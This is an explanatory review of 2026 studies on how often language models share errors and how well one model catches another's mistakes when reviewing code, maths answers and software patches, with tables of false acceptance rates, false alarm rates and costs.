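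The figures for random choice are probably too low a baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models may also agree more because the few questions they get wrong tend to have a tempting wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models and each question, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers coincide, and counted only agreement beyond that.

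The study measured how different two models are by compressing their responses to a separate set of open-ended prompts. Texts that take up much less space when compressed together than separately share patterns. A correction removed the effect of character frequency. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, models that differed more shared fewer errors (rank correlation −0.22, 95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and the direction was the same on all ten benchmarks.

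This is the clearest evidence that differences between models matter independently of their capability, but the relationship is modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

Different models can make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine judges together were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In half of the errors on these items, the judges wrongly saw a contradiction, so the models seem to share a tendency toward that mistake as well as a difficulty with the same items.

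### Shared failures in generated code

A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models may fail on the same task for different reasons. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) looked at which tests each program failed. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers kept the solutions that passed three basic tests, then ran them on ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases per problem.

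Suppose one solution fails three of the ten ordinary tests and another fails four. If their failures were unrelated, they would share 3 × 4/10 = 1.2 failed tests on average. If they share three, the overlap is 2.4 standard deviations above that average. This comparison accounts for how many tests each solution fails, so two poor solutions don't count as correlated just because both fail often.

The average overlap was 2.0 standard deviations above the unrelated level on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Solutions from the same model overlapped more than those from different models, by 0.4 on ordinary tests and 0.8 on edge cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

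Nogueira and colleagues then let groups of solutions vote on each test and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed.

| Solutions in the vote | Share of the possible improvement, one model | Share of the possible improvement, two or more models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Comparing the columns helps to separate the effects of shared difficulty from those of shared training. Because some tests are harder than others, any two solutions are more likely to fail together, and splitting the tests into ordinary ones and edge cases removes only part of that effect. But hard tests affect single-model and mixed groups alike, so the gap of 17 to 20 points is better evidence of errors peculiar to each model. Some of the shortfall that remains in mixed groups must come from the problems themselves.

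Mixing models did not make up for including a weaker one. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems by majority vote, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. These percentages are high because they cover only solutions that had passed the basic tests.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. One problem required programs to work out whether values on a grid were connected. On that problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Many used only totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored the layout. Programs that fail mostly different tests can therefore still share a misunderstanding.

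Stronger models had more distinctive failures in this study, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agreed more in their errors. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to a question, while this study counted shared failed tests within a problem. The strongest models in this study also avoided simple faults that the weaker ones had in common, such as programs that ran too slowly. None of the twelve models was among the largest of its day, so it is still unclear whether the best current models make more similar coding errors as they improve.

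### How much a checker adds to a writer

Shared errors matter for review because they lead a checker to accept wrong work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures the result directly with verifier gain, defined as

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

Suppose a share *a* of the writer's answers is correct, and the checker accepts a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

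*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

If a system keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one, this is also the chance that the final answer is right. The paper tested the prediction on 144 writer-checker pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains well.

The gain from review depends on the writer as well as the checker. With the example reviewer from the beginning, the gain is 19 points when half of the writer's patches are correct, but only 5 points when 90% are.

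Across nine benchmarks, from logic puzzles and matrix multiplication to factual knowledge, checking answers from unrelated models produced the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Differences in capability may explain part of this pattern. When a strong model checks its own work, there is little room for improvement because the writer is also strong, while most of the other models it checks are weaker. How often a checker accepts wrong answers isn't limited in this way. But a strong model's few remaining errors may be hard for any checker to find, so this result isn't clean evidence of a shared blind spot either.

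Some models had also checked their work before the separate check began. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from checking their work again.

None of the nine benchmarks involves code. The results probably apply best to logic errors, which a checker can follow step by step, much as it would in a mathematical solution. A code reviewer can also run the program, which none of these checkers could do. Running it should help most with errors that a short test exposes, and very little with a misread requirement.

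### Claude and GPT-5.5 as each other's reviewers

Xiang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote drafts for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks. The problems appeared after both models' training data ended. Each model then separately reviewed every draft, including its own. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything, and had to return a complete final program. Hidden tests decided whether the program passed.

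| Writer | Draft alone | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Both reviewers improved GPT-5.5's drafts significantly. Claude repaired 26 of the 33 wrong drafts and GPT-5.5 repaired 21, so a second look by the same model provided much of the benefit. At least one of Claude's repairs left the algorithm unchanged and only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading the program.

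Fewer of Claude's drafts needed fixing. As reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of the ten wrong drafts, but GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of the 106 correct ones, while Claude broke 3. The loss from GPT-5.5's review was statistically significant (adjusted *p* = 0.046). Claude spent 86 seconds on a draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the errors that reading alone would reveal. This fits the finding that models which check their work while solving a problem gain little from checking it again.

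No combination of writer and reviewer beat Claude working alone. A GPT-5.5 draft reviewed by Claude cost $0.44 per problem and passed 89.7% of the time, while an unreviewed Claude draft cost $0.23 and passed 91.4%. On these tasks, the money was better spent on the stronger writer than on a review.

The instructions contributed heavily to the broken programs. The reviewer could return the draft unchanged, but it had no separate step for deciding whether to intervene, and its prompt covered inefficiencies as well as bugs. A reviewer can then replace working code with something worse, either because it flags a suspected fault or simply because it favors another method. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct solution that kept numbers in a sorted list with a failing one built around a different data structure. In another, it removed a check that its own draft had used to handle an edge case.

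A reviewer that only reports findings cannot break the code by itself, even when its findings are wrong, so the share of programs broken is not a false alarm rate. A reviewer that edits the code may wrongly object to correct code and still return a version that works, or it may break the code while trying to make it faster.

Running tests before accepting a rewrite would change the comparison. If perfect tests had let the developer keep the original whenever the review broke it, Claude's drafts would have reached 109 passes out of 116 with either reviewer. GPT-5.5's drafts would have reached 109 with Claude's review and 104 with GPT-5.5's own. These are upper limits, since real tests miss faults, but they show that GPT-5.5's reviews harmed Claude's drafts because the rewrites were accepted without testing.

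### A weaker checker with the last word

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. A model generated eight answers to each of 86 competition problems and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%. This gap was larger for the stronger of the two models tested, so choosing did not improve as much as solving did.

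Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points when a stronger model from another family made the choice, and fell by 2.3 points when a weaker model from another family did. With 86 problems, these changes amount to three more correct answers and two fewer, which is very little evidence for a general rule. But the direction matches the results on code and older work by Olausson and colleagues, cited by Xiang and colleagues, which found that code repair helped most when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's drafts.

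In both newer experiments, the outside model's judgment replaced the writer's. Jain's checker made the final choice, and the reviewer in the code experiment wrote the final program. Neither experiment tested a weaker reviewer whose findings somebody verifies, which is closer to how many teams use a second model. Such a reviewer can often be wrong and still help by finding an occasional bug that the writer missed.

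### Separating capability from difference

The reviewer is a different model from the writer whether Claude reviews GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 reviews Claude, but it is better at the task than the writer only when Claude reviews. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the effect of the models' order from the effect of the gap in their ability.

Their table does allow a rough separation of the effect of pairing from differences in model ability, if the effects of writer, reviewer and pairing add up. Each model appears once as writer and once as reviewer in both the two same-model combinations and the two cross-model combinations, so differences in ability cancel out when the two sets are compared.

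| Comparison | Passes out of 232 | Passes out of 232 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviewed | Claude: 210 (90.5%) | GPT-5.5: 194 (83.6%) |
| Whether the models matched | same model: 204 (87.9%) | different models: 200 (86.2%) |

By this calculation, the choice of reviewer made a difference of 7 points, and using a different model from the writer brought no benefit. The second result is based on a difference of four programs, so using a different model could still help or hurt modestly. The calculation also assumes that the two effects add up, which is doubtful when one writer starts at 91% and has little room to improve. Because the reviewer returned a whole program, its score partly measures how well it writes code.

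We can't do even this calculation for Song's comparison, because Claude wrote all the work. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found more of the planted errors than two Claude reviews did, but Song didn't test whether GPT-5.4 would also find more errors than Claude in work that GPT-5.4 had written. Song judged the reviewers' capability by how their developers marketed them instead of measuring it, and GPT-5.4 was from a newer generation than the Gemini models.

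A stricter reviewer can also look more skilled, because flagging more patches catches more of the wrong ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of models that look for defects in code, doesn't attribute its results to using models from different developers, because those models also differ in how readily they report a defect and in how the study sampled them. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers on small hardware designs, recommends combining different models over asking one model repeatedly. But the main problem it reports is that reviewers often reject correct designs, and blocking a change whenever any reviewer objects could make that worse.

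An experiment could separate the two explanations by choosing four reviewers for the same writer.

| Reviewer's measured ability | Same developer as the writer | Different developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to the writer's | the writer's own model in a new session | an outside model that finds equally many faults |
| Higher than the writer's | a stronger model from the same family | an outside model that matches the stronger one |

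The researchers would first measure each reviewer's ability on patches written by unrelated models, so that familiarity with the writer doesn't affect the score. Where possible, they would adjust the pass marks until all four reviewers rejected the same share of correct patches. Every reviewer would get the same request, files and tools in a new session, and would return a verdict with specific findings instead of a rewritten program.

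The main result would be how many wrong patches each reviewer catches among those that another run of the writer's own model has passed. If the outside model of equal ability catches more of these than a further run of the writer's model, the difference between models is useful in itself. If it doesn't, but both stronger reviewers do, a team should choose the best reviewer it can afford, regardless of the developer. Comparing the two stronger reviewers would also show whether a change of developer still helps when the reviewer is more capable.

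With only one writer, an apparent benefit could come from a lucky match between that writer's habits and one reviewer's strengths. Several models should therefore write and review patches for the same tasks, as in the experiment proposed earlier for self-preference. For the wrong patches, a statistical model could then take the form

log odds of passing = reviewer + writer + task + *s* × (same model) + *d* × (same developer).

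The reviewer's term accounts for its skill and strictness, the writer's term for how subtle its errors tend to be, and the task's term for shared difficulty. The coefficient *s* then measures how much more easily a reviewer passes its own model's errors, beyond any effect *d* of sharing a developer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a similar analysis for questions about medical images. It includes only wrong answers, so every acceptance is an error. It also hides from the checker which model produced each answer, so the model's name cannot influence the verdict.

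The labels would also need an audit. If a faulty test marks a correct patch as wrong, every competent reviewer will pass it, and the researchers will mistakenly record a blind spot shared by all the models. In *RTLReviewBench*, unaudited simulation results produced an apparent blind spot in this way. Artificially inserted bugs caused the opposite distortion by hiding how reviewers were missing bugs. The experiment should therefore use errors that agents made in real projects, and people should check at least the patches labelled wrong that every reviewer passed.

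## How many wrong patches get past a separate reviewer?

Some wrong patches will get past a reviewer even if it has a new session, can't see the author's name and can run the code. To measure how many, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review the same 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. Each model reviewed every patch once at each of three effort levels (low, medium and high), for a total of 810 reviews. The effort level controls how much the model thinks, writes and uses tools during a task.

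The patches came from coding agents' public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer received the text of the issue and a copy of the project with the patch as an anonymous commit. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or anything the writing agent had written besides the patch. Its instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

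Shen and colleagues preregistered only the Opus part, publicly filing its hypotheses and planned analyses before the main reviews began. They chose the tests for Sonnet and Haiku after collecting the data, so those results are exploratory.

### How stronger tests supplied the labels

All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so those tests couldn't identify the wrong ones. The labels come from a stronger set of tests that Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built for *SWE-ABS*. A model reads the issue and the official fix, then writes extra tests, including some for related lines of code that no test has run yet. It then writes subtly wrong versions of the fix that pass the benchmark's tests, and adds tests to catch any that also pass the extra tests.

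Fixing one Django issue required passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The official fix converts the password to a string first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 agent patches without the conversion passed. They fail a new test that uses a non-string password.

This example also shows why the labels are debatable, because a request to change how the password is passed doesn't obviously cover passwords that aren't strings. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a check built from a reference fix can reject a valid alternative. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found that the new tests for 53 tasks enforced peculiarities of the official fix, and repaired those tests.

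When Shen and colleagues rechecked all their labels against written rules, they moved eight patches from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail such as the name of a helper function. They moved three from correct to wrong because the official fix handled some input that the patch did not. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Because they made these corrections after the reviews, the changes could have favoured the reviewers. With the original labels, Opus at high effort passes 55% of the wrong patches instead of 45%, but the conclusions of the planned tests stay the same.

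### What got through

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches passed, out of 55 | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 | Average cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
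| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

The reviewer passed at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. All three models caught more at high effort than at low, though the difference fell just short of significance for Sonnet. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, for about five cents more per review, but only one more at high than at medium. Sonnet and Haiku still improved considerably between medium and high, and Haiku at high effort caught almost as many wrong patches as Opus at medium for about a twelfth of the price.

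Opus did no thinking in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, and it passed the patch in all 18. Six of those patches were wrong. The low false alarm rate at that setting is therefore partly a result of Opus passing patches without thinking.

About 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, in a batch of 100 patches, Opus at high effort would reject about 9 of the 17 wrong ones and let about 8 through. It would also reject about 5 of the 83 correct ones, and the review would cost roughly $12. Correct patches would make up 91% of those it accepts, compared with 83% of the whole batch. This is worthwhile if merging a wrong patch does far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

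Running the same reviewer again would probably not catch many of the wrong patches it missed. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict, although 20 repeats are too few to rule out changes in up to about 16% of cases. Adding another model would help somewhat more. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort caught the same 22 of the 55 wrong patches, Opus alone caught another 7, and Haiku alone caught another 5. Both missed the remaining 21, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent. Their misses had a correlation *r* of about 0.57. Both models come from Anthropic, so these results are weak evidence of what another developer's model would add.

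The reviewers' familiarity with Django also complicates these results. Given only the text of the issues, Opus could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes that weren't already in that text. This did not seem to make it a better reviewer. At high effort, it passed 57% of the wrong patches when it fully recalled the official fix, and 31% when it recalled only part of it. It may have compared the patch with the fix it remembered instead of with the issue, or those issues may have been harder. Error rates could be quite different on private code, which the model can't have memorised.

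These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a new context, because their wrong patches had failed the benchmark's ordinary tests, while the ones here had passed them. Suppose an agent writes 100 wrong patches and ordinary tests catch 80. A reviewer that would catch 79 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20 has an overall detection rate of 89%. But if the tests run first, the reviewer sees only the remaining 20 and misses half of them.

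### Noticing a defect and judging that it matters

A reviewer can pass a wrong patch because it missed the defect, or because it noticed the defect but decided that the issue did not require a better patch. Shen and colleagues looked for both causes. For each wrong patch, they had a model judge whether the issue requires the behaviour that the failing test checks.

| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Passed by Opus at low effort | Passed by Opus at high effort |
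| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 | 17 |
| No failing test (wrong on inspection) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the classification of the 32 patches in the third row is right, many of the false acceptances were reasonable decisions. Without those patches, Opus at high effort passed 8 of 23 (35%), and none of the three models showed a clear benefit from more effort, partly because so few patches remain. The classification is uncertain, because a single Claude Opus 5.5 model made it after the main results were known and no person checked it. Even so, it is a reason not to read 45% as the share of serious bugs that Opus misses.

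Reviewers often described a defect in their written feedback but passed the patch anyway. Across all nine settings, they passed a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews they had described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 they had described part of it. They raised no concern in 106. Language models also classified the feedback, again without a human check.

Together with the 146 rejections that named the defect, these reviews bring the total that described it to 257 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches, or about 52%. Reviewers rejected the patch for that defect in only 29%. More effort seems to have helped reviewers notice the defect. Opus described it in 23 of its 55 reviews at low effort and in 36 at high effort. Some of that increase could come from longer feedback, since a reviewer may notice a problem without writing it down.

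When a reviewer has already described a defect and dismissed it, more effort helps little. The reviewer needs a clearer requirement, or someone who can decide whether the defect matters. In the password example, a reviewer might well write that the patch fails for non-string passwords, then pass it because nobody asked for it to handle them. A pipeline that keeps only the verdict would discard that observation.

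### Reviewers that reject correct code

In some tests, reviewers also often reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models had to say whether the code met the written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

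The table gives the false alarm rates of three of the models on the two larger collections of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |

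The longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation could not have led the models to reject the code. The request for a fix seems to have suggested that something needed fixing. The longer prompts also usually reduced false acceptances. GPT-4o passed 3.7% of the buggy MBPP programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain the verdict, but with the explanation it rejected 74.1% of the correct programs. Longer prompts did not always increase rejections of correct code. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected less correct code when it had to explain its verdict and more when it also had to supply a fix.

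Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. Broad claims of faulty logic made up 48%, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. A few rejections may have been fair, because some task descriptions allow more than one reading and the reference solution follows only one. This is the same weakness as in the Django labels, except that here it makes the reviewers look too strict instead of too lenient.

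False alarm rates in the Django study were far lower, from 6% to 20%. Its reviewers were newer models that could run code, and their prompt told them to avoid minor complaints. Of the 232 rejections, 216 included a way to reproduce the problem. Of the 27 false alarms, 18 reported a real defect that the official fix also has, and 5 reported a real defect outside the scope of the issue. The studies differ in too many ways to show which change mattered most, but requiring a failing input with every rejection would have exposed many of the vague claims in the older experiment.

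Jin and Chen tried a stronger version of that rule. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the task description. If the original passed and the fix did no better, they overturned the rejection. The average false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the false-acceptance rate rose by a point or two for most models.

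That improvement comes partly from the benchmark's design, because its tests also define which programs count as correct. A team that copied the method would have trouble with plausible-but-wrong patches, which by definition pass the available tests. Unless the extra tests exposed the fault, the filter could overturn a correct rejection. Running the code to check the specific failure a reviewer reports is safer than dismissing every objection because the test suite passes.

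### An apparent gain from a second pass

Small trials can make a review arrangement look better than it is. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight source files and ran each of several versions of a review pipeline three times on each file. A version with one pass found the planted defect in 14 of its 24 runs, and a version in which the reviewers went over the file again found it in 22. If the 24 runs are independent, the difference has a *p*-value of 0.017, which most people would report as significant.

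The runs were not independent, because three reviews of one file mostly succeed or fail together. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and pipeline version, the reviewers found the defect either every time or never. A fairer comparison treats each file as one observation. The two-pass version did better on five files and equally well on three. If the second pass made no difference, each of those five files would be as likely to favour one version as the other. The chance that all five favour the same version is then

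2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. After correction for the four comparisons in the study, it rises to 0.25.

The second pass also contributed little to the difference. The two-pass version's first pass found the defect in 20 runs, using the same first-pass prompts as the version that found it in 14. So 6 of the 8 extra detections came from variation between runs, and only 2, both in the same file, came from the second pass. The second pass never lost a defect that the first had found.

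Kwon concludes that the trial was too small to show an effect, which doesn't mean there is none. If a second pass did better on 60% of files and never did worse, a trial would need 12 files for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For the same chance when the second pass did better on only 30%, it would need 25 files. Rerunning the same eight files would not help. The same caution applies to paddo's logs, because the serious bugs there also came from only a few changes.

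The Django study avoids this error because it had each setting review each patch once and compared the results patch by patch. But its sample is modest, and the 95% interval for the share of wrong patches that Opus passes at high effort runs from about 33% to 58%.

### What to measure before a reviewer becomes a gate

A team that wants a reviewer to decide which changes are merged should test the reviewer on the team's own recent changes, using only those that passed the existing tests. Including patches that the tests reject would inflate the detection rate, as in the example of 100 wrong patches.

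Someone then has to decide which of these changes are wrong, working from the requirements and without seeing the reviewer's verdict. They need to check accepted changes as well as rejected ones, since wrong changes that were accepted may otherwise go unnoticed until they cause trouble. They also need to recheck more than the cases where the reviewer and the label disagree, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the labels could otherwise change only in the reviewer's favour. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain cases as a separate category and recording which tests the writer could see. A change that is wrong only if the request had an unstated requirement should not count the same as one that loses customers' data.

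The results should include the false acceptance rate, the false alarm rate and the cost per review. The team should also check whether the reviewer identifies the actual fault when it rejects a change, and how often it describes a fault but still accepts the change. If that happens often, people should read the feedback on accepted changes, or any fault the reviewer describes should block the merge until someone decides whether it matters.

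The hard part of measuring a reviewer's false acceptance rate is getting enough wrong patches. To estimate a rate near 45% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 95 of them. If 17% of test-passing changes are wrong, it has to examine roughly 570 such changes. Changes that the team later had to fix are easier to collect, but they include only the errors somebody eventually found. Planted bugs are even easier to get, but they may also be easier to spot than an agent's natural mistakes. Repeated reviews of one change can show how stable the verdicts are, but they don't add to the sample.

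The measurement also goes out of date when the writer changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges saw the patches but could not run them. The more capable the configuration, the more often they accepted its failed patches, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. Correcting a new version's scores with error rates from the previous version raised the error in the comparison between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A team that upgrades its coding agent should therefore test the reviewer again on the new agent's patches, even if the reviewer has not changed.
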